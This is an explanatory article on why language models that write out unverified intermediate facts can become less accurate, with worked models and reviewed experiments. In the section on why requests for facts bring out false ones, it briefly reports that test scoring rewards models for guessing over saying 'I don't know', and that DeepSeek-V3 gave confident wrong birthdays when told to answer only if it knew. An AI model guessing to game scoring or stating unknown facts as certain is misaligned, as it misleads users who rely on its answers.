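# Hallucinated intermediate inferences: why generating more unverified facts can make a language model less accurate

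## What it means for a model to infer unstated facts before answering

Many questions that people ask a large language model leave out information that the answer depends on. For example, "Would a pear sink in water?" doesn't mention density, which determines whether the pear sinks, so the model has to supply that information. It can do so in its internal computation, or it can first write the information out as a statement, because the user asked for this or because its training favours it. An inferred fact is a statement that the model writes before answering and that the question does not contain.

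Some inferred facts are true and supply missing information, while others only sound true. A hallucinated inference is a false or unsupported inferred fact that the model presents as true. An answer that relies on one may well be worse than the answer the model would have given directly. "Hallucination" alone is a broader term, which *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses for any fluent output that is factually wrong, unsupported or unfaithful to the prompt.

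### Questions that leave out a premise

Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give the example of someone who argues that you should take an umbrella (u) because the weather report predicts rain (r). The conclusion u does not follow from r alone, but it does follow from r together with "if r, then u". This conditional is an implicit premise, an unstated fact needed for an argument's conclusion or a question's answer to follow.

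Questions can also leave out facts needed to answer them. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), Geva, Khashabi and colleagues collected 2,780 such yes/no questions in a test set called StrategyQA. Answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires the same comparison of dates as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", but only the second question states it. As a rule of thumb, they call a question implicit if nobody can write out the steps to its answer without adding new content words. The pear question is implicit by this rule, since its steps need "density" or an equivalent word. StrategyQA questions take 2.93 steps on average, according to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023).

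A question can usually be answered from more than one set of premises. Geva and colleagues mention a poor plan for the Aristotle question, which is to list the items Aristotle used and then check whether a laptop is among them. The plan is logically sound, but no encyclopedia contains such a list. A model following this plan has to invent one, whereas a model that compares two dates needs only facts that many documents record.

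The model draws these premises from its parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than given in the prompt. In an example from *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020), a user tells the model that mammals have belly buttons, and the model concludes that a whale has one. The model got the rule about mammals from the prompt and the fact that a whale is a mammal from its weights.

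### Four kinds of inferred fact

An object floats if it is less dense than water, which has a density of about 1 gram per cubic centimetre. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an influential paper on getting models to write out their steps, includes the pear question with a sample answer, which says that a pear has a density of about 0.6, less than water, so it floats. The figure looks plausible but is almost certainly wrong. A pear with that density would float with two fifths of its volume above the surface. Fruit packers float fruit out of its bins to avoid bruising it, but for pears they add salts to make the water denser, as the USDA National Organic Program's *Sodium Silicate* (2011) describes. They do this because pears are about as dense as water or denser, according to the Organic Trade Association's *Petition to remove Lignin Sulfonate*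 (2014). *A simple diagnosis and incidence prediction of the pithy fruit* (Chijiwa, Hayashi and Ushijima, 2002) found that one Japanese variety turns pithy once its density falls below 0.95 of that of water. *Automatic 3D cell segmentation of fruit parenchyma tissue* helps explain why pears are so dense, reporting that their flesh is only about 3 to 5% air by volume, compared with 16 to 27% in apples.

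Whether a pear floats in water depends on the pear. Suppose this one is 0.97 times as dense as water, so it barely floats. The useful inferred fact is "this pear is slightly less dense than water". The model can combine this with the rule that objects less dense than water float to get the right answer. Without that fact or an equivalent one, it can only guess.

If the model instead writes "a pear is denser than water", it can validly infer that the pear would sink, but the answer is wrong because the premise is false. The density figure of 0.6 is also false, but it leads to the right answer for this pear. Someone who counts only right answers will therefore miss some hallucinated inferences. These cause errors later, when a question depends on the exact number or when the pear has a density of 1.02 and sinks.

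An inferred fact can be true without helping to answer the question, as with "Pears grow on trees." People also write down irrelevant facts. For the StrategyQA question "Can one spot helium?", the recorded facts include that helium has no smell or taste, although only its lack of colour affects whether anyone can see it. Irrelevant facts don't always do much harm. When Talmor and colleagues added four distracting statements to the two relevant ones, their model still answered 99.7% of the questions correctly. But they had trained it on examples with similar distractors, so the result is only weak evidence of how a model without that training would handle irrelevant statements it generates itself.

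In the remaining kind, the model draws the wrong conclusion from a true fact. A pear weighs more than a coin, and a coin sinks, but that doesn't mean a pear sinks, because sinking doesn't depend on weight alone. In an everyday example from Hu and colleagues, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option, and error rates ran from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. In a companion test, the models had to tell similar scientists apart, and they made many of their errors even though they gave the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. Checking whether each fact was true would not have caught these errors.

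### Why a request for more facts brings out false ones

The first stage of training fits a model to the distribution of a large body of text. A false statement about an obscure matter can look just like a true one, and where the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model has nothing to generalise from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the resulting errors. It considers a test that uses the model's own probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors into the two groups. The share of errors in what the model generates is at least about twice the share of statements sorted wrongly in this test, less two corrections. Both corrections are small for a well-fitted model and a fact such as a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the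 training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds for any model fitted to a distribution of language, however it produces its words, so Kalai and colleagues reject the explanation that these errors come from writing one word at a time.

Later training could teach a model not to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the reverse, because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing improves the expected score. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two other accounts of hallucination. One is a proof that no language model can be free of it on all inputs, and the other is an explanation based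 on human raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

Unlike the birthday prompt, "Give five facts about pears and water" doesn't give the model the option of not answering. If the model can reliably reproduce only two relevant facts from its weights, it will still fill the other three places with fluent text.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy changes as a model writes more. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote biographies of 183 people at set lengths, and the researchers split each text into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia and then Google Search. About 94.5% of the facts had support at 100 words, and 90.5% did at 500 words. These figures are averages over the whole text, so if the first 100 words of the longer biographies were as accurate as the short ones, only roughly 89.5% of the facts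 in the other 400 words had support. Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations and concluded that the model was running out of facts it knew reliably, partly because accuracy fell more when it kept writing about a single topic than when it moved between several. The facts in a biography don't need to serve as premises for a conclusion, so the experiment helps show how often additional facts are false, but not how they affect an answer.

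### Why a model builds on what it has already written

A model computes each next word from the text in its context, which includes the question and everything the model has written since. Chat systems mark which parts came from the user, but they don't mark which statements are checked facts and which are guesses. Once the context contains "a pear is denser than water", the natural continuation is "so it would sink".

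Experiments by Talmor and colleagues suggest how strongly an answer can depend on its premises. They trained RoBERTa, a small model by present standards, to judge statements such as "a whale has a belly button" from a rule about mammals, leaving it to supply the fact that whales are mammals. They also asked it about such facts separately. It judged 99.7% of the statements correctly when it had all the needed facts right, but only 13.0% when it had them all wrong. Guessing would have given 50%, so the false premises pushed the model to the wrong answer. Talmor and colleagues then wrote the correct facts into the prompt wherever the model had them wrong, and overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. Text in the prompt thus overrode what the weights held. They added only true sentences, but there is no obvious reason why a false one would have less influence.

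Whether a false statement leads to further errors depends on whether later statements use it. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over everything after the first sentence did not fall at all. The facts of Ford's film career can't be inferred from his date of birth. If the next sentence had given his age at the time of a film, the error would presumably have carried over.

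### Lists, chains and reasoning traces

The arrangement of the facts therefore matters as much as their number. In a method called generated knowledge prompting, the model produces each fact in a separate run, starting from the question alone. No run has access to the others, so one false fact cannot cause the next. The harm, if any, comes when the facts are combined into one answer, and it depends largely on the integration rule used to combine them. If four runs state that the pear is less dense than water and one states that it is denser, a majority vote gives the right answer, while choosing the run with the highest confidence may not. A vote among the three wrong birthdays would have had no winner, because they all differed. Separate runs also share the same weights, so they can repeat the same kind of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are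 in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 every time, so a vote could not have produced the correct answer, which is 1. If the model instead lists five facts in a single reply, it generates the fifth with the other four in its context, so an earlier error can affect it.

In a chain, each fact builds on earlier ones. *CoTEVer* (2023), which presents a toolkit for checking models' explanations, breaks the pear question into sub-questions about the density of a pear, the density of water, which of the two is lower, and what happens to less dense objects. It also gives the pear's density as 0.6. If that figure were 1.1, the later steps would follow just as smoothly but lead to the opposite answer. An early error can even change what the later steps are about. StrategyQA breaks the question of whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery into four steps: what kind of battery the car has, what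 that battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave can get that hot. If the first step names the wrong battery, the third may give a correct melting point for the wrong material.

The third arrangement is the least orderly, because the model states facts within a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards its answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before answering. The facts are mixed with plans, calculations and revisions, and their number is not fixed in advance. The model may use a false fact as a premise for the next ten steps, or contradict it a few lines later and drop it. *The Density of Thought* (2026) describes each step as depending on the state left by earlier steps and changing that state for later ones. It also distinguishes steps that contribute new, hard-to-predict content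 from predictable filler, so the length of a trace is a poor measure of how many facts it contains. Researchers test how far an error spreads through a trace by planting one.

### Facts that nobody has checked

In all these arrangements the facts are normally unverified, meaning that the model uses them before anyone has checked them against a source or by some other independent test. A verifier is a separate model, search tool or logic solver that judges whether an inferred fact is true or whether it follows from the premises. The two-stage search of Zhao and colleagues checks truth, and agreed with human judges on 89% of facts. Feng and Hunter use a logic solver, which checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Such a solver would pass the pear chain with its density of 0.6, since every step follows. Models also have some signal of their own reliability. Larger models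 are reasonably well calibrated on true/false questions, according to research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, but a plain request for facts doesn't use that signal.

Generating more unverified facts can help. Feng and Hunter had the model DeepSeek v3.2 write one, two or three linking premises for arguments with a gap. Going from one premise to three raised the share of valid arguments their system recognised from 62% to 72% in one collection and from 48% to 56% in another. But DeepSeek was given the conclusion when it wrote those premises, and the same prompt also had it write a second chain that led away from the conclusion. A model facing a real question does not have the answer to guide it, and it can write a fluent chain that leads to the right answer or away from it. Whether one more unverified fact helps or hurts depends at least on how likely it is to supply a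 missing premise, how likely it is to be false, and how much of the answer will rely on it.

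## Mathematical models of why accuracy can rise and then fall

An inferred fact can help a language model by supplying a missing premise, but once the model has that premise, repeating it adds no benefit, while each additional fact can still be false. Researchers have modeled versions of this trade-off mathematically. Their models differ in what goes wrong as the language model writes more and in whether later steps can correct an earlier error.

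### A small illustrative model

This mathematical model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a language model writes k facts before it answers. Each fact independently has probability u of supplying the missing premise and probability v of being a falsehood that the language model relies on. Otherwise it is inert, like "Pears grow on trees." A single such falsehood makes the answer wrong. If the facts include the premise and no such falsehood, the answer is right. If all k facts are inert, the language model guesses and is right with probability g.

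The chance that none of the k facts is a falsehood is (1 − v)^k. The answer is then right unless every fact is inert and the guess fails. All k facts are inert with probability (1 − u − v)^k, and the guess fails with probability 1 − g. Subtracting these failures gives the accuracy:

P(k) = (1 − v)^k − (1 − g)(1 − u − v)^k

The table gives P(k) for u = 0.3 and g = 0.5.

| Facts written (k) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
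|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.725 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.592 | 0.486 |
| v = 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.742 | 0.847 | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.866 |
| v = 0 | 0.500 | 0.755 | 0.880 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.997 |

With v = 0.05, accuracy peaks at about 0.725 with four facts and falls to about 0.59 with ten. With fourteen, the model does worse than if it had guessed. Lowering v to 0.01 raises the peak to about 0.90 and moves it to eight facts, and with v = 0 accuracy never falls.

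After k facts, one more raises accuracy as long as (1 − g)(u + v)(1 − u − v)^k is greater than v(1 − v)^k. For the first fact, this condition simplifies to u(1 − g) > vg. If the model guesses right half the time, useful facts only have to be more common than falsehoods. If it guesses right 90% of the time, useful facts have to be more than nine times as common. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.05, they are only six times as common, so the first fact lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.885, and later facts lower it further.

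These results depend heavily on the assumption that each fact's chance of being false is independent of the others. Suppose instead that every fact is false on one question in twenty, and that on the other questions each fact is useful with probability 0.3 and never false. The average share of falsehoods is still 5%, but accuracy with ten facts is about 0.94 instead of 0.59, and adding facts never lowers it. Facts can also become less reliable as the model generates more of them, as Zhao and colleagues found when GPT-4o ran out of facts about a person that it could recall reliably. If the first fact has a 1% chance of being false, the second 2% and so on, accuracy peaks at about 0.80 with four facts and drops to 0.56 with ten.

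The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a falsehood. A check that removed four in five falsehoods and kept every useful fact would turn the first row of the table into the second. Whether accuracy falls also depends on the integration rule. If each useful fact counted as a vote for the right answer and each falsehood as a vote for a wrong one, a majority vote would become more accurate as facts were added, because useful facts are six times as common as falsehoods. A falsehood also doesn't always produce a wrong answer, as with the pear density of 0.6. If half of the answers that rest on a falsehood are right, accuracy peaks at about 0.83 with six facts, then falls towards 0.5 rather than zero.

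### Splitting a problem into smaller steps

In a chain of reasoning, the answer depends on every step, so extra steps help for a different reason: they make each step easier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, consider a sum with T additions that a model works out in N steps, each covering T/N additions. A step can fail in two ways. The model can write down the wrong sub-problem, for example by miscopying a number, which happens with probability T/C, where C is the largest task that its training prepared it for. Or it can copy the sub-problem correctly and get its answer wrong, which happens with probability T/(NM), where M stands for the model's ability. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so accuracy is

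A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

where α does not depend on N. The part that concerns sub-answers, (1 − T/(NM))^N, rises with N towards a limit of e^(−T/M), so it never makes further splitting harmful. The fall comes entirely from (1 − T/C)^N, which shrinks with every additional sub-problem that the model has to write down. Without copying errors the curve would never fall, just as the illustrative curve never falls when v = 0.

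A(N) is highest when the number of steps is TZ/(M(Z + 1)), where Z is the solution below −1 of Ze^Z = −(1 − T/C)/e, given by the Lambert W function. This best number of steps is inversely proportional to ability, M, so doubling M halves it. It grows less than proportionally with difficulty, T. Doubling T from C/10 to C/5, for example, raises the best number of steps by only about 54%, because the best number of additions per step also rises by about 30%.

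To test this, Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to do such sums, with a marker in the prompt that set how many additions to do per step. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. On sums with 24 additions, one model got 96% right with five steps, 89% with twelve and 68% with twenty-four. The best number of steps rose with the length of the sum and fell with the number of layers in the model, as the formula predicts. Harder problems can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the marker changed the number of steps for sums of the same length. When further training rewarded the model for right answers, it shifted towards the five-step solutions. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length was more accurate than a nine-layer model trained on solutions of mixed lengths.

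The formula describes the shape of the curve better than its height. The sub-answer part can't exceed e^(−T/M), so 96% accuracy on 24 additions requires M to be at least 588. But M is supposed to reflect how many additions the model can do in one step, and the standard training solutions covered at most twelve per step. For other error functions, Wu and colleagues prove that accuracy goes to zero for very long chains, but they derive only a lower bound on the best length. That bound falls as models improve, but this doesn't show that the best length itself falls.

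Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics. With 60 solutions to each of 30 hard questions, the best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. They varied the length by including worked examples at three levels of detail in the prompts, but they did not fix the length of each solution. A long solution may therefore be a sign that the model was already struggling, which is a general problem with measured length curves. They count steps rather than tokens because a model can add words without breaking the problem down further. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) also presents evidence that the content of a chain matters rather than its length.

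The theory applies only partly to inferred facts. A long sum always splits into shorter, easier sums, but a fact such as the density of a pear doesn't split into easier facts. If a model doesn't know the density, writing more steps about it doesn't help, and each of those steps can still be wrong.

### Errors that become more frequent along a chain

Wu's formula assumes that every step in a chain has the same chance of error. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on tasks that repeat one operation many times. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shifted each letter in a string to the next one in the alphabet, added long integers, or multiplied strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with fixed multiplication rules). If errors were independent and equally likely at every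 step, the share of perfect answers would fall exponentially with the length of the task. It fell faster on all 19 curves measured. The length at which accuracy collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and the task. Four formulas for the collapse fitted the data about equally well, so the experiment establishes that errors accelerate but not which formula describes the acceleration.

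In the letter task, no letter depends on any other, so a wrong letter isn't a false premise for the next one. Errors must therefore become more common in longer strings for some other reason, which Hou and colleagues do not establish.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that as a chain grows, attention, the part of a model that looks up earlier text, spreads over more text and retrieves the current state of the problem less reliably. In their mathematical model, the chance of error therefore rises with each step. With the values fitted for GPT-4o, it is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each earlier step, so the chance of an error-free chain drops below 50% after about 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, this would take about 35 steps. Across twelve language models, accuracy on the paper's main task fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps.

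That task is a puzzle in which the model must turn one ordering of items into another by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed thirty, and under 10% of those that needed more than fifty. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected the hypothesis that the error rate is constant. When Guo and colleagues classified the failures, 35% involved mixing up the positions of items and only 6% were complete hallucinations, so the model lost track of known information more often than it made information up.

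If attention is the limit, better habits shouldn't help much. Guo and colleagues contrast this with a "preference-based" account, in which models fail because they favour the wrong amount of reasoning. They set out what each account should predict:

| Intervention | Preference-based account | Attention account | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions of the best length | At least 5 points | Under 3 points | 0.9 points |
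| A prompt that encourages longer reasoning | Over 10 points | Under 2 points | 0.8 points |

Both results favour the attention account, but they are weak evidence against Wu's theory. Guo and colleagues chose the thresholds for the rival account themselves, and Wu's theory is about accumulating errors rather than preferences. They fine-tuned only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 solutions. In another condition, they told the models how many swaps the shortest solution needed. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, enough to meet the rival account's first threshold. Guo and colleagues think both mechanisms probably contribute.

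The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Attention became more spread out along the chain, but they calculated that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a decline in attention to the most relevant text, which they did not measure separately.

The shape of the accuracy curve doesn't distinguish the two theories either. The curve shows accuracy across puzzles that need different numbers of swaps, not across short and long attempts at the same puzzle, and it only falls. Wu's formula also predicts an accelerating fall across such puzzles, because under it copying errors are more likely in larger problems. A model that does one addition per step copies every sub-problem correctly with probability (1 − T/C)^T, which falls roughly as e^(−T²/C). To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to compare early and late steps within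 chains for the same problem.

Giving the models an exact search program helped far more than either intervention. They solved 76–94% of the harder puzzles with the program and 17–42% without it. The program keeps track of the state for the model, so errors no longer accumulate in the model's text.

### Errors that later steps can correct

In the models described so far, one error makes the final answer wrong. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory in which later steps can correct earlier ones, and claims that accuracy still rises and then falls. The paper combines this theory with experiments on inductive reasoning, or working out a general rule from examples.

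In one experiment, eight models read transcripts of games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and had to infer the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were unusual, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models inferred over 90% of the ordinary rules. The four reasoning models did worse than the other four on the unusual rules. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

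This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size. The DeepSeek-R1 version tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged whether each inferred rule was correct, even though it was one of the models tested.

Annotators sorted the failures of three reasoning models, and in every game 79–95% of them arose while the model was working on a sub-problem. The most common error, at 40–61%, was using arithmetic where it didn't apply, such as calculating the straight-line distance of a chess move. In another 11–26% of failures, the model invented a rule that nothing in the transcript supported. Only these invented rules, a minority of the failures, are hallucinated inferences in the sense used here.

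The theory attributes a further kind of failure, which Jin and colleagues call a summary error, to stopping too early or too late. Only 1–8% of failures were summary errors, and even those don't clearly show an effect of length, since in the appendix's example a model worked out the correct rule and then wrote "vertical" instead of "diagonal" in its answer.

Jin and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors with a template for breaking down the task, worked examples that avoid arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together these raised accuracy on several unusual chess and dice rules by 20–40%. The token limit alone brought moderate gains. But the template suggests looking for "a prime number sequence", and one of the hidden poker rules involves five consecutive primes, so this hint could explain part of any gain in poker.

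The theory represents the model's current belief and the right answer as two points in space. At each step the model receives evidence that points towards the right answer with strength a, plus random noise with variance σ², and moves its belief by a fraction γ of that evidence. Let b be the squared error at the start and r = 1 − γa, the share of the error that remains after a step without noise. If γ and a are constant, the expected squared error after N steps is

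E(N) = b·r^(2N) + s(1 − r^(2N)), where s = σ²γ²/(1 − r²)

The first term is what remains of the original error, and the second is accumulated noise. The sum of the two terms equals s + (b − s)r^(2N), and since r lies between 0 and 1, the error moves steadily from b towards s. This contradicts Jin and colleagues' statement that the sum falls to a minimum and then rises. With b = 4, σ² = 1, γ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, for example, s is about 0.39. Their formula for the best length gives three steps, but the error is 0.56 after three steps and 0.45 after four, and it keeps falling.

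The mistake is visible in the appendix. In the proof for constant steps, the slope of the curve is supposed to change sign at the best length, but the bracket that should change sign doesn't contain the number of steps. In the proof of the general theorem, the noise term is said to grow without limit, but a later remark correctly gives it the finite limit s. The general theorem still fails even though it lets γ vary from step to step, because fractions that shrink as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy all its conditions and, with no other source of error, drive the expected error to zero.

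The general theorem also has a term, Δ(N), for the extra error that arises when some steps are better aimed than others. With a constant γ, any upturn must come from growth in this term. Jin and colleagues assume that Δ(N) never decreases, but they don't derive this from their model, and it isn't always true. If a varies randomly around 0.8 with a variance of 0.04 in the example above, Δ falls from 0.040 after one step to 0.032 after two. The total error still moves in only one direction, because each step multiplies the expected squared error by the same factor and adds the same amount of noise.

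Each step in this theory pulls the belief towards the truth on average, so it also shrinks the errors left by earlier steps. More reasoning can become harmful only if something changes along the way. For example, later steps could carry too much weight, or the evidence could start to favour a wrong answer. A hallucinated inference could shift the evidence in this way if the model treated it as settled, and each further step would then bring the belief closer to the wrong answer.

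## Experiments that vary how many facts a model generates

The formulas show that accuracy can rise and then fall as a language model writes more, but not how often this happens. The most direct test is to give the same model the same questions, change only the number of facts it writes, and count the right answers. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in accuracy can't be due to the model writing longer solutions to harder questions. Few researchers have run such experiments, and the best-known results come from older models such as GPT-3.

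### Generated knowledge prompting

In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write statements that another model then used to answer questions. The prompt contained an instruction, five sample questions with a helpful statement for each, and the new question. The sample statements supply premises without stating the answer. For "Penguins have ___ wings", the sample is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The guidelines for writing samples rule out "Penguins have two wings" because it gives the answer. GPT-3 completed the prompt in M separate runs, usually 20, and the researchers discarded repeats and blanks.

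The answering model, in many of the experiments an 11-billion-parameter model called T5, read the question once by itself and once with each statement in front of it. It therefore made up to M + 1 separate predictions, each of which gave a probability to every answer option. An option's score was the highest probability it received in any of them:

score(a) = max over m = 0, …, M of p(a | q_m)

Here q_0 is the question alone, and q_m is the question preceded by the m-th statement. The final answer was the option with the highest score, so it was based on at most one statement.

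QASC is a set of eight-option questions about school science, each of which requires two facts. T5 answered 48.2% of the development questions correctly on its own and 58.3% with statements generated by GPT-3. It answered 76.9% correctly when given the two facts the question writers used. Many of its errors therefore came from missing facts, and GPT-3's statements supplied only some of those facts. Much of the gain didn't depend on asking GPT-3 for knowledge, because T5 reached 55.8% when GPT-3 simply continued the text of the question. GPT-3 could answer 66.1% of the questions itself after seeing a few examples, so T5 with GPT-3's help still did worse than GPT-3 alone. For a version of T5 already trained on question answering, the statements raised accuracy on QASC only from 81.8% to 84.0%.

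Liu and colleagues then varied M, the number of generated statements. T5's accuracy on QASC generally rose with M, levelled off at 20 and began to decline beyond that. They suggest the decline may come from noisier knowledge. They plotted this curve for only one dataset and one answering model. On another dataset, CommonsenseQA 2.0, they got their best results with five statements, though each could be twice as long.

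Prompt length can't explain this decline, because T5 never read more than one statement at a time, however large M was. Under the scoring rule, if a larger set of statements includes all of a smaller one, an extra statement can change the answer only by making T5 more confident than any earlier prompt did. Accuracy can then fall only if these extra statements turn more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

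GPT-3 drew every statement in the same way, so the thirtieth completion was no less reliable than the first. But the most likely statements tend to come up early and then repeat, so after duplicates are removed, the later statements are increasingly unusual. Even if quality stayed constant, drawing more statements would make it more likely that at least one is a falsehood that outweighs all the others in T5's choice of answer. If 1% of statements are such falsehoods and they occur independently, about 18% of questions will have at least one among 20 statements, and about 33% among 40. One is enough to make the answer wrong, as the illustrative formula for P(k) assumes.

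### Three integration rules

Liu and colleagues compared three integration rules: taking the single most confident prediction, adding up each option's probabilities over all the prompts (a "mixture of experts"), and multiplying those probabilities (a "product of experts").

The pear question illustrates how the rules can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "floats" and "sinks" 50% each when given only the question. Four true statements each raise "floats" to 80%, and one false statement raises "sinks" to 97%. The table shows the resulting scores and T5's measured accuracy on QASC under each rule.

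| Rule | Score for "floats" | Score for "sinks" | Answer | Accuracy on QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.80 | 0.97 | Sinks | 58.32% |
| Sum | 3.73 | 2.27 | Floats | 56.26% |
| Product | 0.0061 | 0.0008 | Floats | 55.94% |

In this example, the highest-probability rule is the only one under which a single false statement leads to the wrong answer, yet it did best on QASC. This is probably because few of the 20 statements bear on any given question. One useful statement can decide the answer under this rule, whereas a sum dilutes its effect with many uninformative predictions. But a false statement can also decide the answer if it produces the most confident prediction. Multiplying the probabilities can also fail. If the false statement had lowered "floats" to 0.1% instead of 3%, the product would also have favoured "sinks".

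All three rules beat the 48.2% T5 achieved without statements, so the choice of rule mattered less than having statements. The comparison covers only the 20-statement setting, so it doesn't show whether a sum or a product would have delayed the decline.

A control experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a statement can lead a model to a wrong answer without being false. They put sentences before each question that GPT-3 had written without seeing the question. On CommonsenseQA, this cut T5's accuracy from 39.9% to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A version of T5 trained on question answering was unaffected, scoring 85.2% without the sentences and 85.4% with them. The highest-probability rule is therefore only as reliable as the model's confidence. On QASC, the unrelated sentences didn't harm the T5 without this training, which scored 49.4% with them and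 48.2% without. Irrelevant text is therefore a less likely cause of the decline on QASC, although this control used no more than 20 sentences.

### How often misleading statements were false

Two language-processing experts rated statements that had changed T5's answer, up to 50 from QASC and up to 50 from NumerSense, a test of numerical facts such as how many wings a penguin has. The raters didn't know whether each statement had changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct. Among those that had led T5 to a wrong answer, they judged 39% harmful, 21% helpful and the rest neutral. A harmful statement was one that supported a wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Of that 39%, 86% were non-factual.

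This is direct evidence that hallucinated inferences can cause wrong answers, but it rests on few cases. The reported percentages imply that the raters found only about a dozen statements that were both misleading and harmful. Only about a third of the misleading statements (39% × 86%) were both harmful and false. Most of the others misled T5 even though the raters saw nothing in them that pointed to a wrong answer, so checking facts would not have prevented all of these errors. The statements that the rule selected were slightly more factual and more helpful than those it passed over, so T5's confidence was somewhat informative about their quality.

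The size of the model that wrote the statements also mattered. On NumerSense, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points, and statements from a 6.7-billion-parameter version raised it by 5.0 points. Statements from versions with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer produced no significant gain. This fits the idea that extra facts help only when useful ones sufficiently outnumber false ones, though small models may also write more statements that are irrelevant rather than false.

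### Reading all the statements in one prompt

Cao and Jiang (2024), in *Knowledge Generation for Zero-shot Knowledge-based VQA*, applied the same idea to questions about pictures. One question requires knowing which national parks are in California and which of those is famous for black bears. A captioning model described the picture, and GPT-3 wrote statements based on the captions and the question. Cao and Jiang gave GPT-3 different worked examples each time to make the statements more varied. The answering model then received the captions, the question and all the statements at once, instead of making a separate prediction for each statement.

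They tested three answering models with up to 20 statements. The table shows percent accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of 5,046 questions. GPT-3 answered only the first 500, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Statements per question | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 39.6 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 37.3 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
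| GPT-3 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 31.7 |

All three curves rise and then fall. OPT lost its entire gain by ten statements, while GPT-3 and UnifiedQA were still well above their starting points at twenty. UnifiedQA stayed at its peak the longest. It used fusion-in-decoder, which encodes each piece of text separately with the question and combines the encodings only when the model writes its answer. OPT and GPT-3 had to read everything as one long passage, and Cao and Jiang suggest that these two models had difficulty understanding it. OPT's prompt was also lengthened by artificial question-and-answer pairs included as examples.

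Length is therefore a serious alternative explanation here, though not for the QASC curve. When a model reads all the statements in one prompt, adding more increases the amount of text, the repetition and the chance of a falsehood at once. Cao and Jiang didn't vary these separately. Replacing the extra statements with filler of the same length would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from length.

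Their human ratings suggest that falsehoods weren't the main problem. Two annotators rated five statements for each of 40 questions on which the statements had changed whether the answer was correct. They judged 94.5% of the statements factual but only 67.0% helpful. At least one of the five was helpful on 90.0% of the questions, compared with the more than 99% expected if helpfulness were independent from one statement to the next. The next fifteen statements could therefore have supplied the first helpful one on at most 10% of the questions, which would explain why the curves stop rising so early.

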